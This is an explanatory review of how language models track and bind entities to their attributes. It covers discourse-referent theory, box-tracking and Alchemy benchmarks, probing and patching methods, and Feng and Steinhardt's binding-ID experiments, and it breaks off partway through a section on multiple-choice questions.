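# Do language models use the entity identities they track?

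## What it means to track an entity and to use what is tracked

Entity tracking is the ability to follow a text about several people, objects or places without mixing them up. A language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before, needs this ability for almost any story, instruction or conversation. Researchers can often recover who is who and who has which trait from a model's internal numbers. But whether the model uses that information when it answers depends on the question.

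A very short text shows what is at stake: "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Who is tall?"

The answer to "Who is tall?" is Alice for the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and Bob for the text "Alice is cool. Bob is tall." A program that kept only a list of the words in each text would have the same list for both, so it would give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The list lacks binding, the association of an entity with its own attributes and not with those of others. An entity is a person, object or place that a text introduces and may mention again. An attribute is information the text gives about an entity, such as a trait, a location or the contents of a box. Entity tracking means keeping the bindings correct as the text goes on, including when the text changes them.

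A program could answer correctly without binding by giving the nearest name before "tall". This shortcut works on this text but fails on "Bob, unlike Alice, is tall," so one right answer on an easy text is weak evidence of binding. Some questions, such as "Is anyone tall?", need no binding at all, because knowing which words appear in the text is enough to answer them.

### Discourse referents and the binding problem

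Linguists worked on this long before language models existed. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Lauri Karttunen imagined a machine that reads a text to answer questions about it. The machine would have to build a file with a record for each individual in the text, and add to that record whatever the text says about the individual. Karttunen's problem was when to open a new record. The text can continue with "It is black" after "Bill has a car", but not after "Bill doesn't have a car", so the machine needs a record for the car only in the first case. In his terms, a phrase like "a car" establishes a discourse referent exactly when a later pronoun or definite phrase can refer back to it. The referent doesn't have to exist in reality, since "Bill saw a unicorn" can just as well be followed by "The unicorn had a gold mane".

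In the early 1980s Irene Heim and Hans Kamp independently built formal theories on this idea. Heim took over the image of the file, as Zeevat, in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, recounts. She treated the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to the context, and phrases such as "a donkey" and "the donkey" as variables with conditions attached, a step that Partee (2015), in *Irene Heim in the History of Formal Semantics*, calls radical. Kamp's version has a compact notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) explains with a farmer and a donkey. "A farmer chased a donkey" becomes

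[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

with the discourse referents before the colon and the conditions on them after it. "He caught it" adds two new referents, v and w, and the condition caught(v, w). The hearer then settles who "he" and "it" are by setting v = x and w = y.

In the same notation, the text about Alice and Bob is written as [x, y: Alice(x), tall(x), Bob(y), cool(y)]. The referent x is distinct from both the name "Alice" and the trait "tall". Swapping the two traits changes the conditions but not the referents. The notation specifies what a reader has to end up with, but not how a brain or a network could store it.

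Psychologists came to that second question through vision. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposes that people register colours and shapes separately and in parallel across the whole visual field. Focused attention then joins the features found at one place into an object. In the paper's first experiment, six people searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. Finding a green T among brown Ts and green Xs took longer as the number of letters grew, which implied a scan of about 60 milliseconds per letter. Finding a blue letter or an S among the same distractors took only about 3 milliseconds longer for each added letter. Noticing that a feature is present therefore seems to be a different operation from noticing that two features belong to one object.

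The theory predicts that observers without focused attention will form "illusory conjunctions", joining the colour of one object to the shape of another. Treisman and Schmidt produced such errors by showing observers three coloured letters flanked by digits and having them identify the digits first. The cause is disputed, and *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes the errors to the complexity of the double task rather than to a lack of attention to bind the features. Whatever the cause, the brain spreads the parts and properties of objects over distributed codes, so, as Treisman (1996) put it in *The Binding Problem*, some mechanism has to bind the information about each object and distinguish it from the rest. Her candidates included cells tuned to particular combinations, spatial attention and synchronised firing.

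Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, extended the problem to language models, using short texts that say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They point out that any solution has to use the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the text, because where Alice lives is true only in this text. A model can store a lasting fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, in its weights, the numbers that remain fixed after training.

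### Where a transformer could hold a binding

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Alice is tall." has four tokens. At each token position, the model holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a series of layers, each of which reads it and adds to it. Qwen3-32B, the open model that *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) focuses on, has 64 layers. In the early layers, the vector at "tall" encodes little more than the word itself, but in later layers it can also encode that the word describes Alice.

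Each layer adds to the stream through two kinds of component. One is a small network, the MLP, that works on each position by itself. The other is the attention head, which copies information between positions. From the vector at each position i, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the keys at all positions j up to and including i, and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

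weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The queries and keys determine where a head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. This mechanism shares only the name "attention" with Treisman and Gelade's theory. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

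One simple way a model could answer "Who is tall?" uses two attention heads. While the model processes the first sentence, one head copies information about Alice to the token "tall". At the end of the question, the other head's query matches the key at "tall", so it copies that information to the final position, where it raises the logit of "Alice".

An attention head reads only from its own position and earlier ones, so the vectors over "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." are the same whether the next question is "Who is tall?", "Is anyone tall?" or "Who came after Alice?" If information in those vectors matters for one question but not another, the difference must come from what later positions read from them.

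### Probing, patching and steering

A head can copy information about Alice from her own sentence to the later token "Bob", and the usual tool for detecting this is a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that an experimenter trains on activations to predict some property. Here, the experimenter would collect thousands of texts of the same form, with ten possible traits, record the vector h at "Bob" in each, and fit a matrix W so that the largest entry of Wᵀh corresponds to the trait of the person described just before. Suppose the probe gets the trait right 90% of the time on new texts, where guessing would give 10%. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Alice's trait is then decodable at "Bob", meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations on inputs outside its training set.

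However, the experimenter built that probe, and the model contains nothing like it. W identifies a direction along which "tall" texts differ from the others, but we don't know whether any head or MLP in the later layers responds to it.

Patching addresses this by replacing activations in one run with those from a run on a different input, to see whether the answer follows. Feng and Steinhardt set the procedure out in four steps, which for this text look like this:

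1. Run the model on the target text, "Alice is tall. Bob is cool."
2. Run it on a source text, "Alice is short. Bob is cool."
3. Replace the activations at "Bob" in the target run with those from the source run.
4. Ask "Who is tall?" and read off the logits.

The two texts differ only in Alice's height, so the patch swaps only what "Bob" carries about her height. In this invented example, the logit of "Alice" is 5.0 above that of "Bob" both before and after the patch. Patching "tall" and the full stop after it cuts the lead to 0.3. On these figures, the model answers from Alice's own sentence, and the copy that the probe read with 90% accuracy has no measurable effect. A careful experimenter would also patch all of Bob's sentence, as Bogdan and Lindsey do, in case the neighbouring tokens carry copies too.

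Two refinements of patching recur in this literature. One is to freeze the later tokens of the text, as Feng and Steinhardt do, so that they stay as they were in the target run when an earlier token is patched. Otherwise a patch at "tall" would also change what "Bob" copies from it, and the experimenter could not tell which route the effect took to the answer. The other is to patch only the keys, which changes where later heads copy from, or only the values, which changes what they copy.

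Steering works by addition. The experimenter averages the activations at a chosen token over many texts in which the trait is "tall", does the same for "short", and adds a multiple of the difference to the activation in a new run:

h′ = h + λ(v_tall − v_short), where v_x is the mean of h over texts with trait x

Patching transfers every difference between two runs, which can include more than an experiment is meant to test. Bogdan and Lindsey wanted to know whether a model detects that two neighbouring characters have opposite traits by combining the two traits at one token. Patching in activations from a text with such a conflict would have transferred the already computed result along with the trait, so they used steering instead. Because steering with a large λ can break the model, they scaled their vectors to a tenth and compared steering in each direction with steering in the opposite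 direction. They reasoned that general damage would look much the same both ways, while a real effect should reverse.

### Four claims about one piece of information

Writers on this subject often say that a model "represents" or "keeps track of" something. That can mean any of four things:

1. The information is decodable.
2. Changing it can change the answer.
3. The answer depends on it in normal running.
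4. The model uses it for this task but not for that one.

In the invented experiment, the first claim holds but the second does not. The reverse is also possible in principle, because a model could use information encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

The step from the second claim to the third is easier to overlook. If an experimenter adds a strong enough vector for "Bob" at the final token, a model will probably answer "Bob" whatever the text said. This shows that the last layers respond to such a vector, but it is poor evidence that the model ordinarily finds its answers that way. To support the third claim, an experimenter has to show that the model can't answer correctly when the information is removed, or that its answer changes to match when the information is replaced with a value that ordinary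 texts also produce. An intervention that has no effect is ambiguous too. If two places hold the same information and either is enough, patching one of them changes nothing even though the model relies on the pair.

Testing the fourth claim requires applying the same intervention to at least two tasks. Bogdan and Lindsey report a real case that resembles the invented one. In the model they tested, Bob's tokens carry information about Alice in an encoding nearly separate from the one for Bob himself. Patching that encoding changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on the answer to whether anyone in the list was tall. So it makes little sense to call information used or unused without naming a task. Information counts as used for a task when changing it inside the model changes the answer to that task as predicted. Requiring the predicted change excludes interventions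 that merely garble the output. For example, if the source text makes Carol the tall one, the patched model should say "Carol".

### Which piece of information

Studies of entity tracking can examine different things. An entity's identity is which entity it is, written x in Kamp's notation. A model might mark it by the entity's name, by its place in the order of mention, or by an abstract tag carried by both the entity and its attribute, which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID. The attribute is what the text says about the entity. A probe that finds both "tall" and "cool" at the last full stop has decoded two attributes but no binding, which is not enough to determine who is tall. A probe that finds "the person mentioned first" has decoded an identity but no attribute.

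Probes and patches can also target the answer after the model has retrieved it. In the late layers at the end of "Who is tall?", the vector already encodes "Alice" as the next word. A probe there will succeed whenever the model is about to answer correctly, and a patch there will nearly always change the output, but neither shows what the model retrieved the answer from. The word "Alice" might be decodable at her own name, at "tall" as the owner of the trait, and at the final token as the reply, with a different role in each place. Bogdan and Lindsey train their probes on traits, while some of Feng and Steinhardt's interventions shift the tags and leave names and traits where they are, so a null result from the first kind of study does not contradict a positive one from the second.

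## What behaviour and probes show on their own

The simplest way to study entity tracking is to ask a model about a text and score the answer. With a text as short as the one about Alice and Bob, a model can take several shortcuts. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that prevents many of them, and later studies have reused it.

### The box task

Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve operations, which put objects into a box, remove them, or move them to another box. A shortened version with three boxes could read:

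"Box 1 contains the key, Box 2 contains the cup and the lamp, Box 3 contains the rope and the coin. Remove the key from Box 1. Put the shoe into Box 1. Move the coin from Box 3 to Box 2."

The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and it gets credit only if it names every object in the box and no others. Here the right answer is the cup, the lamp and the coin. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios from 100 everyday nouns. They asked about all 7 boxes before the first operation and after each of the 12 operations, for a total of 91 questions per scenario.

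The box-tracking task assigns contents to boxes at random, so having read that eggs usually end up in bowls doesn't help a model. It includes no operation that empties a box outright, because after "empty Box 3" a model could ignore everything the text had said about Box 3. The test texts also don't share a starting pattern, meaning the number of objects in each box, with the worked examples, so a model can't answer by copying an example and changing the nouns.

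Kim and Schuster's most useful choice was to report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box in question. Each operation affects at most two boxes, so many boxes still hold their original contents, and a model that copies the opening sentence will get those right. Kim and Schuster also compared the models with a baseline that randomly picks up to three objects from those that share a clause with the box. For Box 1 in the example, it would pick from the key and the shoe and would sometimes be right.

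Of the four models in the main comparison, only text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, consistently beat this baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations on a box, it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. The original GPT-3 and two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, mostly repeated the opening description. The Flan-T5 models were accurate on boxes whose final contents matched their initial contents and close to zero on the rest, so an average over all boxes would have made them look better at tracking changes than they were.

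The model text-davinci-003 might have imitated the wording of the two worked examples in its prompt. To check, Kim and Schuster made the examples and the test share almost no words, replacing "Box 1" with "Container A" in one of them. Accuracy fell only a little, and only on boxes with more than two operations. The model had more trouble with operations like "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which don't name the objects and so require knowing what is in Box 1. On these, its accuracy started above the baseline but fell quickly toward it as the number of operations grew.

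Kim and Schuster argue that a transformer should be compared with a person who has the text in front of them, because it can look back at every token. Most people arguably could not keep seven boxes in mind through twelve operations from memory. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with the task themselves when they could see the text, though they didn't run a formal study.

### Training on code

GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 differ in at least two ways: the later model was trained on code as well as text, and OpenAI tuned it with human feedback. Kim and Schuster therefore compared six models from the two series. The three trained on code, including code-davinci-002, which had received no human feedback, did better than the three trained mainly on text. Kim and Schuster speculate that writing correct code requires keeping track of variables, so training on code would encourage tracking more strongly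 than training on ordinary prose does.

OpenAI had disclosed little about these models, so other differences between them could have affected the comparison. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated it with pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained further on code. The code version was clearly better on boxes whose contents had changed for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. For Llama 2 at 7 billion and Gemma at 8 billion, the gains were small, and neither version beat the random baseline once a few operations had affected the box. The paper concludes that the improvement is consistent across model families and sizes, which overstates the results for those two pairs.

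Training on mathematics, which is also highly structured text, helped little. Llemma, a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama trained further on mathematics, got 47.9% of the changed boxes right, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama itself. A smaller pair of models shows why the breakdown by operations matters. The 7-billion-parameter Llama was right on 97.9% of untouched boxes and 4.3% of changed ones. A version tuned on arithmetic scored 89.3% and 5.9%, so it was slightly better at tracking despite a lower overall average. Tuning for instructions and chat helped base models but had mixed effects on code models, although the best score on changed boxes, 64.9%, came from an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Code Llama.

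I would put the case for code as likely but unfinished.

None of the base models were trained on the same amount of extra ordinary prose, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of code from the effect of more training. Kim and colleagues note that some of the mathematical data sets were far smaller than the code data, which creates a related problem for the mathematics results.

All of these scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they shouldn't be read as limits on current ones. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, for problems with several operations because it performed well on them.

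### What a right or wrong answer leaves open

Suppose a model correctly answers that Box 2 contains the cup, the lamp and the coin. It may have kept a record of every box and updated it after each sentence, like the machine Karttunen imagined. Or it may have waited for the question, gathered the objects that any clause places in Box 2, and dropped those that a later clause removes. Carried out without mistakes, both procedures give the same answers on every text in the data set, so we cannot tell from accuracy scores which one the model used. Tang and colleagues report that probes inside CodeLlama-13B favour the second. A crude program that lists every object mentioned in the same clause as the box would also be right about Box 2, but wrong about Boxes 1 and 3.

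Behavioural tests can narrow the possible explanations if they differ enough from the training. Kim and Schuster trained T5, a smaller text model, directly on the box task, and it reached near-perfect accuracy on new texts of the same kind. When the training texts were limited to two operations, it was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences. But accuracy dropped substantially when the test used different wording from the training, and with both changes together T5 did no better than the random baseline. So what T5 learned depended partly on the phrasing, which the test on similar texts had not revealed.

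Wrong answers are hard to interpret too. The GPT models scored lower when Kim and Schuster asked about one box at a time than when they asked about all seven, although the story was the same. In the 2024 comparison, the smaller models often broke the required format or left boxes out, so Kim and colleagues had to restrict the models' output to well-formed answers. A low score can therefore come from trouble with the reply or from a lost binding. Kim and Schuster also caution that some other skill, such as working out the meaning of a sentence from its parts, might explain the differences between models.

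### Decoding the state of a beaker

Probes avoid problems with output formats because they take the activations directly. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used them on BART and T5, which are small by present standards. Both have an encoder that processes the whole input, with attention in both directions, before the model generates any output. The vectors for the opening description of a beaker can therefore carry information about what happens to it later, which is impossible in the left-to-right models described earlier.

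Their main data set, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Li and colleagues first trained the models to predict the next instruction. Then they froze the encoder and averaged its vectors over the opening description of beaker b, which gives a single vector h_b. For each possible state s, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", they computed a vector e_s with the same encoder. The probe is a matrix W, and its prediction is the state with the highest score:

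predicted state of b = argmax over s of e_sᵀ W h_b

The probe correctly identified the contents of 75.5% of beakers for T5 and 75.0% for BART. Guessing that every beaker still held its original contents was correct for 62.7%, and a probe on a transformer with random weights was correct for 64.9%. For T5, the probe got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases, while guessing no change never did. In TextWorld, a second data set built from text adventure games, the probe on T5 got 96.9% of entities right. Li and colleagues concluded that models can learn simple representations of a described situation from text alone.

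Kim and Schuster divided the Alchemy results into three groups. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker had not changed. In another 24.9%, it had started with liquid and ended up empty, which can often be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the opening description with later instructions. The probe was right on 86.8% of cases in the first two groups and 3.1% in the third. This removes most of the evidence that the Alchemy probe had found tracking through a series of changes. The models may still have tracked those changes, since this probe may have missed the information.

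Li and colleagues also tested whether the decoded vectors affect what the model writes. They took two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They then replaced the encoding of the second beaker's description in the first text with the corresponding encoding from the second text, so that the result should represent both beakers as empty. When the model continued from this patched encoding, the share of its instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART, compared with no patch.

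That is evidence that the encoding of a beaker influences the next instruction, but its scope is narrow. The patch transfers emptiness, a state that a single instruction can determine, and the experiment used synthetic texts that the models had been fine-tuned on. Li and colleagues say that it does not establish whether a model's mistakes come from errors in the encoded state.

### Failing to capture the state, or failing to use it

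Shubham Toshniwal, a co-author of the code study, returned to the same models in his doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022). He reasoned that a model with a usable record of the beakers should prefer instructions that someone could carry out, which excludes pouring from an empty beaker. He built 100 Alchemy situations, gave BART a set of candidate next instructions for each, and checked whether the one to which it gave the highest probability was possible. BART chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with 45.6% for random choice, which had a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

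Toshniwal concluded that such models are "either not capturing the world state or not using it", but his test can't distinguish between the two. To see what would help, he trained two more versions of BART with access to the true state. One learned to write out the state and to predict the next instruction as separate tasks. The other sometimes wrote out the state and then the instruction.

| Training of BART | Single beaker correct | All beakers correct | Possible instruction chosen |
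|---|---|---|---|
| Next instruction only | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48% |
| State and next instruction as separate tasks | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| State sometimes written before the instruction | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

The state figures in the first row come from Li and colleagues' linear probe, and those in the other rows from prompting the model for the state, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, a model that reports the state of single beakers with over 90% accuracy picks an impossible instruction in more than a quarter of situations. The version with the better record of the state also chose slightly worse instructions, but the gap of four situations in a hundred could be chance.

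This result may be compatible with the patching result, where the same kind of model responded to a change in the encoded state, because the two tests used different criteria. The patching experiment counted an instruction as wrong only if it involved a beaker that the text had just emptied. Toshniwal's test required an instruction that was possible given the contents of all the beakers after every earlier step. A model could encode and use the effect of a recent "drain" but lack, or ignore, most of the rest. That would fit the 3.1% on hard cases, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

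Earlier in the thesis, Toshniwal used chess to test tracking without a probe. He trained transformers on games written as lists of moves, in a notation where "f1b5" means the piece on f1 moves to b5. He then gave a model the moves so far and a starting square such as "f1", and checked whether the next square it predicted was legal for the piece there. The notation omits the type of piece, so the model has to infer it from earlier moves.

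With 15,000 training games, the model's prediction was legal 74.0% of the time when the starting square came from the move actually played, and 65.5% when it belonged to another piece that could move. With 200,000 games, these rose to 97.7% and 91.9%. The score depends on the model's own prediction, so success is evidence that the model both tracks the pieces and uses that information. The lower figures for the other pieces suggest that the model partly imitates common play, a possibility Toshniwal also raises.

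### When the accuracy belongs to the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up a skill that the model lacks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. As Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe the purpose, a control task helps establish that a successful probe has uncovered structure in the model and has not just learned the task. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on labels that have been assigned at random but consistently, for example one random label for each word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

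selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The invented probe from earlier predicts Alice's trait from the vector at "Bob". For the control task, the experimenter randomly assigns each name a trait, such as "short" for Alice and "young" for Carol, and uses it as the label whatever the text says. The model has no reason to encode these random traits, so a probe can succeed only by finding the earlier character's name in the vector and memorising which trait goes with it. In an example with invented numbers, a linear probe gets 90% on the real task and 25% on the control task, while a larger neural network gets 94% and 88%. The selectivities are 65 and 6 points. The larger probe is more accurate but gives much weaker evidence about the model, because it does almost as well on random labels.

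In a check that they compare to a control task, Li and colleagues tried to decode the state of one entity from the tokens of another. In Alchemy this worked barely better than always guessing the most common state. In TextWorld it worked almost as well as using the right entity's tokens. For T5, accuracy was 93.2%, against 94.6% with the right entity. The vectors at "key" therefore held nearly as much information about the chest as the vectors at "chest" did, so high accuracy at an entity's own name did not show that the model kept the entity's attributes there in particular.

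A probe can have high selectivity and still read a different property that correlates with the intended one. The Alchemy probe could get most of its score from each beaker's original contents, because these usually matched the final contents. Shen and colleagues note that many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs may only be recognising words. In a study of people and traits, a probe for height could read the order of the characters if the tall one always came first. Experimenters can prevent this by varying order and trait independently, but they can only remove correlations they have thought of.

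Even when a probe reads exactly the intended property, the model may not need that property for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which certain linguistic properties did not help with the judgement. Probes could still decode those properties, and much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In synthetic tasks, probes decoded properties with accuracy well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the data.

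Their finding needs some adjustment for a general language model, which is trained to predict all sorts of text. Almost any fact about Alice could help it predict some continuation. Copying her trait to "Bob" may therefore be useful for prediction even if the model doesn't use that copy to answer "Who is tall?"

### Reconstructing activations from features

Shen and colleagues turned the ordinary, or decoding, probe around. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a set of known properties, using a form of linear regression, and then measures how much worse the prediction gets when one property is missing. The measure is unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the regression fails to reproduce:

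UV = 1 − R²

contribution of f = UV(all features except f) − UV(all features)

Unlike decoding accuracy, this puts the contributions of different features on one scale and shows whether a feature adds anything once the features correlated with it are in the regression.

Their first example is wav2vec2, a speech model. Leaving out the phonetic features damaged the reconstruction of its activations more than leaving out the speaker did, even though a decoding probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, at the best layer for each. In the upper layers of a version tuned to identify speakers, leaving out the speaker did more damage. A decoding probe could still recover speech sounds there with some success, although the phonetic features added almost nothing to the reconstruction.

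The second example concerns the noun-and-verb problem. In BERT, a text model, leaving grammatical features out of the regression made the reconstruction worse, even when the regression still included word identity. So grammatical probes on BERT probably don't succeed because of word identity alone.

Shen and colleagues did not study entity tracking, but their method would also apply to it. An experimenter could reconstruct the vector at "Bob" from the current name, its position, Bob's trait and Alice's trait, then repeat the reconstruction without Alice's trait. If the unexplained variance rose from 0.40 to 0.42, in a made-up example, her trait would explain two per cent of the total variance on top of what the other features explain. The result would depend on the choice of features, and describing one feature in more detail can inflate its contribution, as Shen and colleagues warn about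 their own rankings.

They also stress that the method is observational. An attention head can respond to a direction that accounts for two per cent of the variance and be unaffected by one that accounts for half.

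## Interventions on the tags that bind an entity to its attributes

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model answers questions by matching binding IDs, which are tags that an entity shares with its attribute. If so, swapping the tags on two countries should make the model place each person in the other's city, even though the names and countries in the text stay the same. In their main experiment, this happened almost every time.

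### A content vector plus a tag vector

That experiment used texts like the earlier example, in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The text doesn't mention "Bangkok", so to say which city Bob lives in, the model must find his country and recall its capital.

On the binding ID account, the model numbers the pairs, with 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The vector at each name encodes the name and the number, and the vector at each country encodes the country and the number. The numbers are abstract, so 0 would serve equally well for Carol and Italy in another text. Feng and Steinhardt further suppose that each vector is a plain sum:

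activation at entity e with ID k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at attribute a with ID k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is a content vector and b is a tag vector. The tag on a name and the tag on its country can be different vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a match. The example text then gives four activations:

- Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(0)
- France: f_A(France) + b_A(0)
- Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)
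- Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)

The vector at "France" contains nothing specific to Alice. An alternative is direct binding, in which the model copies Alice's name into the vector at "France", much as an attention head copied it to "tall" in the two-head method described earlier. Either kind of model would answer the question correctly.

### Swapping activations between texts

The first experiment distinguishes the two accounts. It uses a second text, in which Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Japan, and copies the activation at "Italy" over the one at "France" in the first text. If the binding ID account is right, the new vector is f_A(Italy) + b_A(0), which has the same tag as Alice, so the model should now answer that Alice lives in Rome. If the direct account is right, the new vector contains Carol's name, so the model should find no match when asked about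 Alice.

If this account is right, copying "Carol" over "Alice" should also make the model answer "Paris" when asked about Carol. Copying both the name and the country should make it answer "Rome" for Carol and give no clear answer for Alice, who is no longer in the activations.

Feng and Steinhardt tested Meta's LLaMA-30b on 100 texts. They asked about all four people and compared the log probabilities of the four capitals, with an unpatched run as the control. The capital they predicted had the highest log probability in each condition. When they replaced both items and asked about the missing person, the model spread its predictions about evenly. The token after a name also carried binding information, so they always patched it with the name.

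### Moving activations to other positions

A model could pass this test without tags by using token positions, for example by pairing the earlier name with the earlier country. The second experiment addresses this by moving activations without altering them. The LLaMA models and Pythia, another family of open models, use rotary position embeddings, in which each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The heads apply this rotation in every layer, and the model adds no position vector to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change a vector's apparent position by changing the angle.

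Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names one position at a time until they had traded places, then did the same with the two countries. If the model bound names to countries by position, a full swap should have reversed its answers. Swapping the names changed almost nothing, and swapping the countries only slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, no matter whom the question was about.

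They treat this as a bias towards recent text and correct for it when measuring accuracy by subtracting each candidate's median log probability, taken over all texts and questions, from its log probability on the current question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Paris −2.0 and Bangkok −1.5 when asked about Alice, and Paris −4.0 and Bangkok −0.5 when asked about Bob, so Bangkok scores higher both times. The medians are −3.0 for Paris and −1.0 for Bangkok. The corrected scores are then +1.0 for Paris and −0.5 for Bangkok when asked about Alice, and −1.0 and +0.5 when asked about Bob, which gives the right answer for both people.

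The correction doesn't use the true pairings, so it can't introduce them into the result. But with the correction applied, the accuracies below measure whether the binding influences the answer, which is a weaker standard than how often the model would have answered correctly without the correction.

### Exchanging the tags

The third experiment changes only the tags. Nobody can observe a tag vector alone, because adding a constant to every tag and subtracting it from every content vector would leave the activations as they were. The difference between two tags is recoverable, though:

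Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0) ≈ mean activation at the second country − mean activation at the first country

Averaged over many texts, the countries themselves cancel out, since each is as likely to come first as second. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples. They then added Δ_A to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the one at "Thailand":

- France: f_A(France) + b_A(1)
- Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

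Alice still has tag 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok. Exchanging the tags on the names should have the same effect. Exchanging both sets should restore the original answers, because Alice and France would again have the same tag (1).

The table gives the corrected accuracy for LLaMA-30b, scored against the original text. The random vectors have the same length as the estimated differences but point in random directions.

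| Tags exchanged on | Estimated difference, first person | Estimated difference, second person | Random vector, first person | Random vector, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 99% | 100% | – | – |
| Countries | 0% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| Names | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

The score compares only the two capitals that belong to the text, so a model broken by the edit would score about 50%. An accuracy near zero means the model almost always favoured the other person's city. The last row is also hard to explain as damage, because nearly all the original answers return after twice as much editing.

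The experimenters also tested Pythia and LLaMA models of various sizes on texts with three pairs, shifting every tag by one place and checking whether the answers shifted too. They did in all the sufficiently large models, and more reliably as size increased. The comparison omits LLaMA-65b because of the computation required. Tags also determined the answers for people and fruits, for colours and shapes, and for sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capitals of France and Thailand respectively". In that last form, all the names come before all the countries, so the tags can't just mark words that share a clause.

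Another version binds three things together, such as a name, a country and a hobby. Feng and Steinhardt kept one of the three constant within each text, asked the model for one of the other two given the remaining one, and tried all six arrangements. Swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy to 3% or less, while swapping both left it at 99% or more. With one item constant, however, the model still had to distinguish only two combinations.

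### The space of possible tags

So far a tag could be one of a few fixed symbols. To see what else would work as a tag, Feng and Steinhardt first removed the distinction between the two pairs in a text. They subtracted the estimated differences from the second pair, which gave everyone and everything tag 0, and accuracy fell to chance. Then they added new vectors of the form

ηΔ(1) + νΔ(2)

with one choice of η and ν for each pair. Δ(1) and Δ(2) are the differences between the first tag and the second and third tags, estimated from texts with three pairs. They fixed the vector for one pair and varied the other across a grid, using LLaMA-13b to save computation.

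Accuracy was near 50% when the two vectors were close together and consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations with negative coefficients, which don't correspond to any pair in the original texts. The tags therefore behave like points in a continuous space, and the model can use almost any two points that are far enough apart. Later work built probes on this space to read out whole propositions. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare the tags, since the product of a query and a key can measure closeness. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) fits that idea, since it isolates one part of the queries and keys that encodes order of mention and another that encodes the words themselves.

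The fall to chance itself shows that the model's answer depends on the tags in this task. The edit left the names, the countries and the rest of the text in place, including the full stop after each sentence, where copies of "Alice" or "France" could have survived. If any of this had been enough to answer the question, accuracy would have stayed high.

The experimenters used the same erasing step to test whether tags carry over between tasks. In the capitals text with three pairs, they erased the tags and put back tag differences estimated from one of several tasks. Differences from the capitals task itself brought accuracy to 88%. Differences from the "respectively" sentences gave 87%, from fruits 80% and from shapes 71%, while random vectors gave 31%, about chance. Differences from short biographies gave only 47%. The biographies describe an occupation in a full sentence, and an edit at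 a single token was unlikely to capture the tag on a whole sentence.

### An exception in multiple-choice questions

The result was different for a task that defines two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then presents a film review and asks for the right letter. LLaMA-30b could not do this when the options came before the review, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a model tuned to follow instructions.

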